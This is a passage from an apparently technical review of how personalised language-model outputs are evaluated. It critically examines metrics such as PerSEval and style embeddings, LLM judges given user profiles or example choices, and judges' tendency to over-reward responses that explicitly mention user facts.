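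Two summaries can differ by the right amount and both be wrong. A system might give Alice a summary about the prime minister and Bob one about protests, when neither asked for that topic. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a system's summaries can move away from what readers wanted without changing its responsiveness, as long as the distances between the summaries, and from each summary to the article, stay the same.

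Their measure, PerSEval, therefore multiplies responsiveness by a penalty factor between 0 and 1. The factor falls if even the system's best summary of an article is far from what its reader wanted, or if a summary is much less accurate than the best one. High accuracy can't raise the score above the responsiveness value, so a good generic summary isn't mistaken for a personalised one. Later work has adopted the measure. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025), for instance, uses it to test whether extra training data improves personalised summaries.

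However, the penalty for inconsistency is very harsh. It depends on how a summary's shortfall from the best one compares with the average shortfall for that article, so small differences count as much as large ones. Suppose four summaries are at distances of 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.32 from what their readers wanted. Under the published settings, the best summary keeps more than 99% of its responsiveness score and the other three keep almost none of theirs, although all four are about equally accurate. This may help explain why the five personalised news systems in the study scored between 0.01 and 0.05 out of 1 on the preferred version of the measure.

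Dasgupta and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with human judgment and a Spearman correlation of 0.62. (Pearson measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.) The 169 students in the human study rated how similar the two summaries in each pair were, from 1 to 6, but none of them judged a summary meant for them. The researchers put those ratings into the same responsiveness formula and took the accuracy penalty from automatic metrics. A high correlation therefore suggests that the distances software measures between summaries are similar to those people perceive. It is weak evidence of whether readers would prefer the systems with the higher scores.

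The correlation is also imprecise. It compares only ten systems, so a Pearson correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.93. Dasgupta and colleagues tried 11 settings of the penalty and chose the one that gave the highest correlation on this data. The result also depends heavily on the distance measure inside PerSEval. One version, based on METEOR, has a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with one of the human-based scores but a Spearman correlation of −0.10. A few systems with extreme scores can produce that combination even when the order of the rest is unrelated to the human ratings.

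### Measuring style directly

Another fix is to replace the general similarity measure with one built for style. A style embedding is a vector from a model trained to place texts in the same style close together and texts in different styles far apart. An authorship classifier is trained to identify the writer, often from small habits such as the short sequences of letters and punctuation they tend to use.

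Jangra and colleagues tested two style embeddings alongside word-overlap metrics and LLM judges. Each of their 636 test items has a reference text and two candidates, and the metric has to pick the candidate closer in style to the reference, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the easiest version, one candidate is by the same author as the reference and the other is by someone else, and the two are different kinds of writing, such as an email and song lyrics. In the next, both candidates are the same kind of writing. In the hardest, a language model wrote both candidates for the same request, but only one was based on a sample of the author's writing.

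| Accuracy (%) | Different kind of writing | Same kind of writing | Model output with or without a style sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 86.9 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| ROUGE-1 | 85.8 | 69.5 | 61.3 |
| StyleDistance (a style embedding) | 92.6 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| Majority vote of five metrics, no LLM | 91.4 | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 |

The embedding beats word overlap when the candidates are different kinds of writing, but does worse when both are model outputs, the comparison that matters most for personalisation. Its similarity scores for the two outputs differed by only 0.01 on average, against 0.19 in the easiest version. BLEU did surprisingly well at comparing the two outputs, and GPT-4.1's lead over it could be due to chance. Jangra and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more stylistic habits for word-overlap metrics to detect, but they also warn that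 the model may have seen some of these public texts in training and reproduced phrases from them.

In the last column, the "correct" answer is whichever output the model wrote with a style sample, even if the model made poor use of it, so the column doesn't measure agreement with people. The researchers inspected the outputs and found that many lacked the writers' ellipses, unusual capitals or slang, so some of the metrics' errors may be cases where there was little style to detect.

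*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) has the same ambiguity. A classifier trained on texts by Proust, Céline and Yourcenar named the right author for at least 94.7% of the human-written texts held back for testing. When language models imitated the three authors, it named the intended one 66.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Either the imitations were often poor or the classifier relied on features that a good imitation can lack, and we can't tell which without human readers.

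In a small separate study, Jangra and colleagues measured how often human annotators agreed with each other, rather than with the metrics. The annotators agreed on content in 78% of cases, on style in 64% and on how useful a text was for copy-editing in 40%. None of them was the author, so even high agreement wouldn't show that the author would accept the text as their own. An author's acceptance also depends on what the text says. Earlier research on style transfer found that a system could inflate its style score by returning random sentences in the target style, whatever the user had asked for.

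### Where a reference text still helps

Reference metrics work best where few answers are acceptable and the user wrote one of them. Predicting a star rating is the clearest case. If the user gave four stars and the system predicts two, the error is two stars, and nobody has to interpret a similarity score. Email subject lines come fairly close, because the message limits what a sensible subject can be.

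For longer ghostwriting, measuring similarity to the user's text is a cheap way to notice that a new version of a system writes less like its users. Combining metrics helps because word-based and style-based metrics make different mistakes. In the hardest of Jangra and colleagues' tests, the five-metric vote did about as well as GPT-4.1 at a fraction of the cost. But the texts have to be long enough. On Reddit posts, which averaged about 40 words, even their best combination of metrics, which included GPT-4.1, was right only 53.6% of the time on model outputs.

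Any such test should also give the system another person's texts in one run, as Salemi and colleagues did. Without that run, the whole rise from 0.379 to 0.586 on email subjects would seem to come from knowing the user, when almost half of it came from seeing an email, whoever wrote it.

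## Asking a language model to judge from a description of the user

Most chat requests have no reference text. A short profile of the user is easier to get, since many people will give their age, job and country on a sign-up form. An LLM judge can read that profile alongside two responses and predict which one the user would choose.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared the judgments of language models with the choices of the people whose preferences they were meant to represent. Researchers were already using such judges to score personalised systems, often without making this comparison.

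### Comparing the judge with the user's own choice

The judge receives a user's profile, a question and two responses. It predicts which response the user would most likely prefer and rates its certainty from 1 to 100. A rating of 1 to 20 means the profile offers little or no evidence for the choice, and 81 to 100 means it contains direct and explicit evidence. The researchers then compare the prediction with the user's actual choice.

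Dong and colleagues used four datasets, but only PRISM records people's preferences between chatbot answers. Its profiles contain nine facts, such as age, religion and employment status. In OpinionQA, the two "responses" are possible answers to a survey question, and the profile includes political party and ideology. In the other two, Empathic Conversations and Personal Reddit, the judge must identify which of two texts the person wrote.

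The results below are for GPT-4, in a version from May 2024.

| Dataset | What the judge predicts | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which chatbot answer the person rated higher | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Which survey answer the person gave | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | Which essay the person wrote | 49.8% | 59.1% |
| Personal Reddit | Which reply the person wrote | not tested | 94.6% |

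(The paper attributes the comparison without a profile to another model, Command R+, but the matching figures with a profile are GPT-4's, so the label is probably a mistake.)

Accuracy with a profile averages 72.5% across the four datasets, compared with the 80% or more that an earlier study reported for ordinary LLM judges. The 72.5% overstates performance because it includes Personal Reddit, where one text often openly reflects a fact in the profile. Dong and colleagues doubt that this task measures personalisation at all. Accuracy on the other three datasets averages 65%.

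On PRISM, the judge was right 68.5% of the time with no information about the user, and adding the user's profile raised this by only 4.3 points. Most of its success therefore came from recognising the answer that people in general would prefer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two answers in a PRISM comparison is often so much better than the other that the profile hardly matters.

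Dong and colleagues also gave the same task to 30 third-party annotators, all American, who read profiles from OpinionQA and predicted the answers of the people described. Three annotators judged each of 300 cases. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 on the same cases and an average of 59.6% for individual annotators. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as people, but neither did well. Two annotators agreed with each other about 60% of the time, which Dong and colleagues call reasonably consistent, although two people answering at random would agree about half the time.

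### Why a profile can carry so little information

Dong and colleagues blame much of the judge's poor accuracy on what they call persona sparsity, meaning that the facts in a profile often have little to do with the preference being judged. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, is very little help in predicting what they like to drink.

Suppose the question is whether a user would rather have an answer in bullet points or in prose. People are evenly split, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The profile describes a 58-year-old nurse. Imagine that people in their fifties are 1.1 times as common among those who like bullet points as among those who like prose, and that the same is true of nurses. If the two facts are independent within each group, the odds multiply:

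odds = 1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21

This gives a probability of 1.21/2.21, or 55%, that the user likes bullet points. A judge that made perfect use of the profile would pick bullet points for every 58-year-old nurse and be wrong 45% of the time. Suppose the history shows that this user once asked for an answer as a list, and that people who like bullet points make such requests six times as often as people who don't. That request is far more informative than the two facts in the profile, and it raises the odds to 7.3 and the probability to 88%.

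Real profiles seem to be nearly this weak on many questions. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Hu and Collier that profile variables usually explain less than 10% of the variance in how people label texts. If a profile explains 10% of the variance in a preference, the best prediction from it has a correlation of √0.10, or 0.32, with the preference itself. When preferences follow a bell curve centred on indifference between two responses, the accuracy of that prediction is:

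accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(0.32)/π ≈ 60%

GPT-4's results on OpinionQA and Empathic Conversations are close to this figure. A more capable model might use the profile better, but it can't recover information missing from the profile.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that descriptions of people's values predicted their survey answers with less error than descriptions of their age, gender, education or nationality. But it is hard to know in advance which facts a judge will need. In *Is He Extroverted?* (2026), annotators read about a person facing a choice and listed the missing facts most likely to affect that choice. On average, only 59% of what one annotator listed overlapped with the others' lists.

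A judge can also fail to use information that the description contains. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE-Bench*, built synthetic users whose chats about work contain clues to their personality, which determines the kind of emotional support that suits them. Personalised models mostly relied on surface similarity between the history and the request, and missed the connection between the work chats and the support the user needed. Dong and colleagues note that a profile's predictive power is hard to quantify, so we can't tell from their results whether errors come from a poor profile or from the judge reading it poorly.

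A thin profile might even lower accuracy. With only a person's education, ethnicity or location, GPT-4 was between 59% and 61% accurate on PRISM, well below the 68.5% it achieved with no profile. Perhaps it gave the single fact too much weight and the quality of the answers too little. But Dong and colleagues reported about 73% with religion alone in an earlier version of the paper, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on this result.

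### Letting the judge abstain

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose keeping only the verdicts for which the judge states high certainty. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 weighed the penalty for an error against the penalty for giving no answer. If the penalty for leaving a case undecided is a fifth of that for a wrong verdict, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is at least 80%. Under this policy, the judge would leave the nurse's case, at 55%, undecided.

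With the certainty threshold set at 80, GPT-4's verdicts divide as follows:

| Dataset | Share of cases kept | Accuracy on kept cases | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 12% | 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Empathic Conversations | 1% (4 cases) | 100% | 59% |
| Personal Reddit | 46% | 94% | 95% |

Abstaining raises accuracy on the cases the judge keeps because it sets aside those where its accuracy was closer to chance. It doesn't make any individual verdict better. On OpinionQA, the judge is 80% accurate on the 16% of cases it keeps and 60% accurate on the other 84%, which averages to about 63%, the same as before.

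A judge's stated certainty is useful only if it tracks correctness, and in some models it doesn't. GPT-3.5 reported high certainty in 97% of OpinionQA cases but was right in only 57% of them, about the same accuracy as on the rest. Command R+ reported high certainty in two of roughly 3,000 cases. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge comparing stories gave most cases the top confidence score, which leaves little room to sort them by confidence.

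GPT-4 was highly certain less often when the profile contained fewer facts about the user. On OpinionQA, cutting the profile to three facts reduced the number of highly certain verdicts from 480 to 239, and cutting it to one left fewer than 1% of cases above the certainty threshold. On PRISM, cutting the profile to three facts reduced the number only from 120 to 115. This suggests that many of those PRISM verdicts depended on the quality of the answers, and that the 90% accuracy may have little to do with personal fit. Running the judge without a profile on the same 120 cases would help test this.

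Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was more accurate than the human annotators on high-certainty cases. It was right on 38 of its 48 cases (79%), and the annotators' majority vote was right on 30 of their 42 (71%). The eight-point gap has a standard error of about nine points because there were so few cases. GPT-4 and the annotators each chose their own high-certainty cases, so one set may have been easier.

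The bigger problem for an evaluation is that the cases left after abstention aren't a random sample. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that simulated respondents were most accurate for people with common patterns of answers and on questions where most people agree. If judges are also most certain in these cases, abstention will mostly remove people with unusual tastes, whom a generic response is least likely to suit.

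Suppose a new assistant satisfies 70% of typical users and 30% of unusual ones, and the two groups are the same size. Its true satisfaction rate is 50%. If 90% of the cases the judge keeps come from typical users, the measured rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%, even if the judge is right about all of them.

More recent work on abstention offers statistical guarantees. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a method that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit, as long as new cases resemble the human-labelled ones used to set the threshold. For a personalised judge, those labels would have to come from the kinds of users it will serve. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, warn that when a judge chooses among many responses, higher confidence may not mean fewer disagreements with people. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that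 a signal from inside the model indicates when to abstain better than the margin in the judge's output does. These methods filter verdicts more carefully, but they don't give the judge any more information about the user.

### Predicting from a person's explained choices

In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced the profile with examples of a person's own judgments. They recruited 32 professional annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies. In one task the annotators chose the more helpful reply, and in the other the more harmless one. They could also answer "neutral" in either task. Each task had 21 annotators, who made 100 judgments each (4,200 across both tasks). Software logged their clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had decided.

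To predict a new judgment, a language model reads between one and eight of that person's examples. It first predicts whether the person will have a preference at all and, if so, which reply they will prefer. For each annotator, 40 judgments supplied the examples and the other 60 tested the predictions. With three possible answers, random guessing scores 33%. These are the average accuracies over four models and four numbers of examples:

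| What the model sees | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person (base judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices and spoken explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The setting He and colleagues recommend uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples with explanations. It raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. They chose it from 64 settings by its results on the test judgments, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three settings were significantly better than the base judge on harmlessness, and none were on helpfulness.

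Examples could help by making the task clearer, whoever they came from. He and colleagues checked this by giving the model examples from other annotators. Averaged over all settings, the target person's own examples gave 47.7% on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness, compared with 45.0% and 47.1% for other people's. These differences of about three and four points are the best evidence in the study that the model learned something about the individual.

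Always guessing each person's most common answer did about as well as PersonaJudge's average setting. It scored two points higher on harmlessness and four points lower on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The likely reason is that the base judges rarely chose "neutral". On harmlessness, they did so in about 1% to 2% of cases, while annotators did so in 44%. A judge that never answers "neutral" can't score above 56% on harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.2% without examples, which means it was right in roughly 84% of the cases where the annotator had a preference.

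Much of the difficulty, then, is in predicting whether the person will have a preference at all. The design may have made this harder, because He et al. balanced the examples between neutral and non-neutral judgments wherever they could, which hides how often the person says "neutral". Guessing the person's most common answer uses that information.

He and colleagues also looked at cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged the same pair. A prediction based on the majority is always wrong in these cases, whereas PersonaJudge matched the annotator's answer 36% to 37% of the time. They argue that this success must come from information about the individual, but the evidence is weak because guessing at random among three answers would be right 33% of the time. Accuracy was also lower for annotators who often disagreed with the others, for whom a judge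 of average taste is least adequate.

The method is a lot of work for the user. Making a judgment took just under a minute, and explaining it took about five more, so eight explained examples would take around three-quarters of an hour. The method may need more than eight, because its two prediction steps draw their examples separately. Recording interface logs takes no extra time for the user, but adding them lowered accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that summaries, such as how long someone spent on each reply, might work better than the raw list of events they used.

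### Turning choices into written preferences

*SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the explanations instead of asking users for them. Its benchmark, SenseBench, contains 400 real requests to an online chatbot, many with several turns of conversation, in eight categories such as maths, translation and role-play. Three annotators each chose the better response in 1,000 pairs.

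For each category, the method starts with ten pairs and the annotator's choices:

1. A language model writes a short statement for each pair about why this person might have preferred the chosen response.
2. The judge decides all ten pairs again under each statement in turn.
3. A program tries every combination of statements, 1,023 in all, and keeps the one whose majority vote best matches the person's choices.
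4. The statements in that combination then vote on new pairs.

A user has to make ten choices per category, or 80 for all eight. Ten choices is little data for selecting among 1,023 combinations, especially since people don't always make the same choice twice, so the best match may partly reflect chance.

On new pairs, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 66.9% to 72.8%, and that of Llama3.1-8B from 60.3% to 67.9%. The average gain over four models was 7.4 points. GPT-4o scored 64.0% without any information about the annotators' preferences. The method's gains varied widely by category. Qwen3-14B improved by 23 points on translation but not at all on maths.

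These accuracies don't show how much the judge learned about each annotator. All three annotators chose the same response in 49% of pairs, and in the other 51% two agreed and one differed. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would therefore have an average accuracy of 0.49 + 0.51 × 2/3 = 83%. In principle, a judge with no information about individuals could score ten points higher than SenseJudge.

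Li and colleagues compare SenseJudge with judges that received no preference statements, so the gain could come partly from having explicit criteria and several votes. SenseJudge also scored 90.6% on RewardBench, against 84.6% for GPT-4o. RewardBench tests general response quality and involves no individual users, which suggests the method helps with judging in general. Giving the judge preference statements written for a different annotator, much as He and colleagues did with examples, would show how much of the gain comes from using the annotator's own preferences.

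The verdicts also depend on the order of the responses. Swapping them changed Qwen3-14B's choice in 19% of pairs, with or without SenseJudge.

Neither method uses a long conversation history, and in both studies the annotators judged replies to other people's requests. Balepur and colleagues tested judges on real users of a personalised research assistant. They gave four LLM judges six worked examples and the material the users had seen, such as papers and highlights, and had them predict whether the user had liked a given output. The test paired each disliked output with two liked ones, so always answering "liked" would be right about two-thirds of the time. None of the judges was more accurate than that.

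## Why judges over-reward visible personalisation

An LLM judge can also consistently favour some feature of the text, and adding test cases doesn't correct this bias. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports such a bias. LLM judges rated personalised responses higher than people did, and several gave extra credit to responses that openly mentioned something about the user.

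In the study, a model extracts facts about a user from past conversations, selects the ones that matter for a new request and writes a response that uses them. Human annotators checked each of these three stages. The past conversations were 550 real ones by 50 users of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The researchers treated conversations from one internet address as one person's, so some of these users may be households or offices.

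### Extracting facts about the user

The open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B inferred stable facts about each user from their history, such as that the user is a Java developer. Three annotators then judged whether 1,983 of these inferred facts made sense, given the conversation. The facts described 47 of the real users and 30 invented users from three synthetic benchmarks. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations.

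The most common fault was overgeneralisation, which accounted for 53.9% of the 1,225 doubtful or wrong facts. For example, the model inferred from a single translation request that the user "is learning French". In another 16.1% of cases, it treated the content of a task as information about the user, such as recording five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. A judge given such a profile may follow it faithfully and still reward the wrong response.

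The extraction prompt made these errors more likely by telling the model to be exhaustive and encouraging it to infer facts from hints. The researchers then kept any fact with a stated confidence of at least 0.4, a level the prompt describes as "weakly implied or uncertain". A more cautious system would probably make fewer mistakes. The comparison between real and synthetic conversations is more reliable, because the researchers used the same prompt for both. The breakdown by type of fault is less certain, because GPT-5.4 sorted the faults and its instructions singled out overgeneralisation as especially important.

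Many of the errors could be fixed. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' labels. It flagged 93% of the faulty facts, but about four in ten of the facts it flagged were not faulty. When the extraction model revised the flagged facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90% in a trial with 250 facts.

### Choosing which facts matter

For the second stage, the researchers combined the real users' facts with 41 requests from LIMA, a dataset of instructions written by other people. The annotators and five language models labelled 3,973 combinations of fact and request. The models' labels were "yes" two to three times as often as the annotators' labels, and matched one another better than they matched the annotators'.

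The models erred mostly by selecting facts that people would have left out. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best of the five on the test data, selected 84% of the facts that most annotators considered relevant, but only 37% of the facts it selected were relevant. The reported scores imply that about 18 in every 100 facts were relevant, and that Claude would select about 40 of the 100, including 15 relevant ones. A program that selected no facts would be useless for personalisation, yet it would agree with the annotators' majority in 82% of cases, compared with 72% for Claude.

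Part of the gap may come from the wording of the task. Annotators and models were told to answer "yes" if a fact would change the response "in ANY way", including its tone or examples, so almost any fact could qualify. In one example, the user asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, and one fact was that the user is creative. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered yes because the explanation could draw on creative processes, which is a defensible reading of the instruction. After training on the annotators' labels, it answered no, on the grounds that the definition would stay the same.

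People seem to have asked whether a fact would make a worthwhile difference, which is closer to what a user cares about. Zhang and colleagues report that refining the prompt helped only marginally, so the prompt's wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Training helped much more, raising the share of Qwen3-4B's selections that people considered relevant from 27% to 61%. However, the share of relevant facts that the model found fell from 94% to 67%. The appendix describes a test set of only five requests, so these gains may not carry over to other topics.

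The gap could also be wider than it appears. According to a caption in the paper, the annotation screen showed the models' votes for reference. If annotators saw those votes throughout the study, they may have agreed with the models more often than they would have on their own.

Errors compound across the first two stages, fact extraction and fact selection. If 58% of extracted facts are acceptable, 37% of selected facts are relevant, and these properties are independent, only about one in five facts used in a response is both acceptable and relevant.

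### Comparing personalised and generic responses

In the third stage, the five models wrote responses using only facts that most annotators had marked as relevant, so overselection can't explain the ratings. The three annotators saw the user's profile, a request and two responses in random order, one generic and one personalised. For each relevant fact, they rated which response they preferred given that fact, from 1 (strong preference for the generic response) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (strong preference for the personalised one). They gave 1,101 ratings on 80 pairs of responses.

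People judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be equal to or worse than the generic ones, but the average rating of 3.18 slightly favoured personalisation. Responses by GPT-5.4 and Claude averaged just above neutral, while those by Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below it.

The same five models also judged the pairs. All of them rated the personalised responses higher than people did:

| Rater | Average rating | Excess over people | Correlation with people |
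|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | | |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Llama's ratings were the most inflated, but they also came closest to ranking the responses as people did, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change a rank correlation. The inflation matters more when a developer tests whether memory improves an assistant by comparing its answers with generic ones. Llama's ratings would suggest a clear improvement where people saw hardly any. The inflation matters less when a developer is choosing between two personalised assistants, as long as Llama overrated both by the same amount.

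A correlation of 0.38 is low, but the annotators' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.325 with one another. If a fourth annotator agreed with the others to the same extent, that person's expected correlation with the average of the first three would be roughly:

0.325 / √((1 + 2 × 0.325) / 3) = 0.44

The best judges therefore ranked these responses nearly as well as another annotator did, though the annotators agreed only modestly with each other about which were better.

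### Rewarding the mention instead of the change

Suppose a user interested in machine learning asks how to get better at public speaking. A generic response recommends rehearsing aloud, recording a practice talk and speaking more slowly. One personalised response begins "Given your interest in machine learning..." and then gives the same advice. Another adapts the advice without mentioning the interest, suggesting that the user present a recent paper to a small reading group and explain its main graph without jargon.

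Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of response "mechanical attribute invocation". A response that does change the advice can also personalise it badly. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), the same researchers' blog post about the study, gives the example of a chatbot that recommends a computer-themed holiday because the user once mentioned being a software developer.

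A judge can easily detect when a response mentions the user's profile, because the same words appear in both. To recognise real adaptation, the judge has to compare the advice with what anyone would get, then work out whether the difference is useful to this user. Relying on mentions works only when they come with real adaptation. This explanation is plausible, and one experiment fits it. Spohn and colleagues raised a judge's scores just by telling a model to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user.

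Models may make such mentions for a related reason. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) attributes much over-personalisation to "attraction bias", a tendency to repeat and extend wording already in the prompt. In its example, a user asks about a moody cat, and the prompt also contains a note that the user loves a lively home full of people. The note is irrelevant to the question but makes the model more likely to bring up social gatherings. The same tendency could affect a model when it judges, though that would need a separate test.

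To measure the effect on judges, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 identify the responses that explicitly mentioned a relevant fact, then compared each judge's average rating of these with its average rating of the rest. People rated the responses with a mention only 0.03 points higher, and GPT-5.4 rated them only 0.07 points lower. The open-weight judges were highly sensitive to mentions, and several of them rated responses with a mention higher.

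Claude, by contrast, rated responses with a mention 0.39 points lower, a much larger penalty than people gave. An assistant tuned to Claude's ratings might learn to leave its assumptions about the user unstated. That would be a loss in some conversations, because a remark such as "I've assumed you still avoid gluten" lets the user correct the assumption.

Explicit mentions can't account for all of the inflation. Claude penalised them and still rated personalised responses 0.25 points higher than people did. For Llama, the gap was 0.84 points. If half the responses contained a mention, each mention would have to add about 1.7 points to explain that gap, on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. The judges probably also overvalued changes to the advice itself. They were asked for a preference in light of one fact at a time, which may have encouraged this.

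The comparison also mixes the effect of a mention with the quality of the model that wrote the response. Claude mentioned a user's facts in only 5% of its responses, and annotators rated its responses among the best. The group without mentions therefore contains more of Claude's responses, which could hide a mild preference for mentions. A cleaner test would have people rate the same response with and without the opening phrase.

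Models that mentioned facts more often in their own responses also rewarded mentions more as judges. The rank correlation was 0.90, which would suggest that a model's writing habits carry over into its judging, but it is based on only five models. With five models, a correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings match except for one swap between neighbours. Five of the 120 possible orders match at least this well, so the probability of such a match by chance is about 4%, or 8% if an equally strong negative correlation would also have counted as a finding.

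Self-preference could produce the same pattern, because each model judged its own responses along with the others'. If a model rates its own responses higher for any reason, and those responses are full of mentions, it will appear to reward mentions. Leaving each judge's own responses out of the calculation would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a check.

### How much the human ratings can show

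The human ratings are also an imperfect standard because they came from third-party annotators, not the users. Zhang and colleagues also averaged those ratings, which can hide differences between people. If one annotator rates mentions half a point higher, another half a point lower, and the third is indifferent, the average sensitivity is zero. The reported 0.03 therefore doesn't show that each annotator was indifferent, let alone that each user would be. Language Interaction Lab warns, about its own data, that a single averaged human standard removes the variation that personalisation is supposed to serve.

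The researchers also trained reward models on these averaged ratings. The models learned a single standard from just 80 pairs of responses, so their weak correlation with people's judgements doesn't show whether a model trained on one person's ratings could learn that person's standard.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has ratings from the target users themselves, and these also suggest that automatic evaluators overvalue personalisation. Its 87 participants compared answers written with and without memories drawn from their own ChatGPT use. The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use those memories:

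| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use personal context whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The automatic evaluators, which also had access to the memories, chose the answers with memories substantially more often than the users did. The researchers picked queries for which memories changed the answer a good deal, so the percentages don't describe everyday requests. Encouraging a model to use more personal context also changes more than how often it mentions personal details, so the table is evidence against heavy personalisation in general but can't isolate the effect of those mentions.

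### Scoring guides that require a mention

Some judges reward mentions because their instructions tell them to. *Towards Natural Personalization* introduced RealPref, a benchmark with 100 synthetic users and 1,300 preferences. The users express their preferences in various ways, from direct statements to hints spread over several conversations, within histories of up to 247,000 tokens. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then scores open-ended answers from 1 to 5 on three criteria. One of these is "preference awareness", based on the assumption that a model which is aware of a preference will mention it when using it. In shortened form, the scale is:

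| Score | Preference awareness |
|---|---|
| 1 | No mention or reflection of the preference |
| 2 | Mentions the preference, but incompletely or incorrectly |
| 3 | States the preference correctly, but the answer would suit any user |
| 4 | States the preference correctly and integrates it into the answer |
| 5 | States the preference correctly and centres the whole answer on it |

One RealPref user finds gym routines monotonous and prefers spontaneous activities such as dancing at community events. If this user asks for ways to stay active, one assistant might acknowledge the preference and then list gym classes and a weightlifting schedule. That answer could score 3 for awareness. Another assistant might suggest a salsa night and a street festival without explaining why. This answer is better and clearly reflects the preference, so a score of 1 seems wrong, but every higher score requires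 the answer to mention the preference. A strict judge could easily give it a 1, two points below the first answer.

The criterion is reasonable because RealPref tests whether a model can find a preference in a long history. A correct mention is good evidence that it did, while a suitable answer might just be lucky. But RealPref's questions are designed so that a natural answer would tend to go against the preference, so a suitable answer is already some evidence that the model used the history, even if it doesn't mention the preference.

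RealPref also scores "preference alignment" and "answer quality" separately. The list of gym activities would do badly on alignment, so reading all the scores would reveal the problem. But the top alignment score also calls for "tailored suggestions and explanations", which could favour answers that mention the preference. One supplementary experiment reports only awareness scores for Mem0, a system that stores extracted memories, and a simpler method that retrieves relevant passages from the history. When users had only hinted at their preferences over several conversations, Mem0 scored 4.29 and retrieval 3.70. Mem0 may have helped the model find more preferences, or may just have led it to state them more often.

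One of the methods tested on RealPref could directly encourage models to mention a user's preferences without making use of them. It shows the model three examples of good responses, and the first begins "Given your preference for boutique guesthouses with a personal touch". A model that copies this opening will gain awareness points even if its recommendations don't improve.

Comparing the judge with human raters doesn't reveal this fault if both use the same rubric. On 100 answers, awareness scores from humans and Claude Sonnet 4 had a Pearson correlation of 0.875. The human raters were graduate students who had contributed to the project and practised with the exact rubric Claude received. Their agreement suggests that Claude applied the rubric much as they did, but it doesn't test whether a user would want the mention.

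A rating guide can also reward answers for using more personal details. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) includes a guide for rating shopping chatbots on conversations with fictitious customers. An answer that refers to a known preference but stays general gets 3 out of 5, and the top score requires "integrating multiple profile details". If only one detail matters to a purchase, a chatbot that uses just that detail does not meet the requirement for a 5. This could be common, since people considered only about a fifth of the facts in Zhang and colleagues' study relevant.

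*LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring guide that gives less credit for empty mentions of the user's details. It tests assistants on synthetic histories of app use, such as food orders and journeys. The judge compares each personalised response with a generic one without being told which is which. It scores coverage of the user's relevant needs separately from depth, which is whether the response uses the evidence to personalise meaningfully instead of giving generic advice. A response that mentions a detail and then gives stock advice should therefore score poorly on depth. But both scores still measure how much personalisation a response contains. All 300 questions also have relevant evidence in the user's history, so the benchmark has no question for which the best response would leave the user's details out.

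## Judging which parts of a long history still apply

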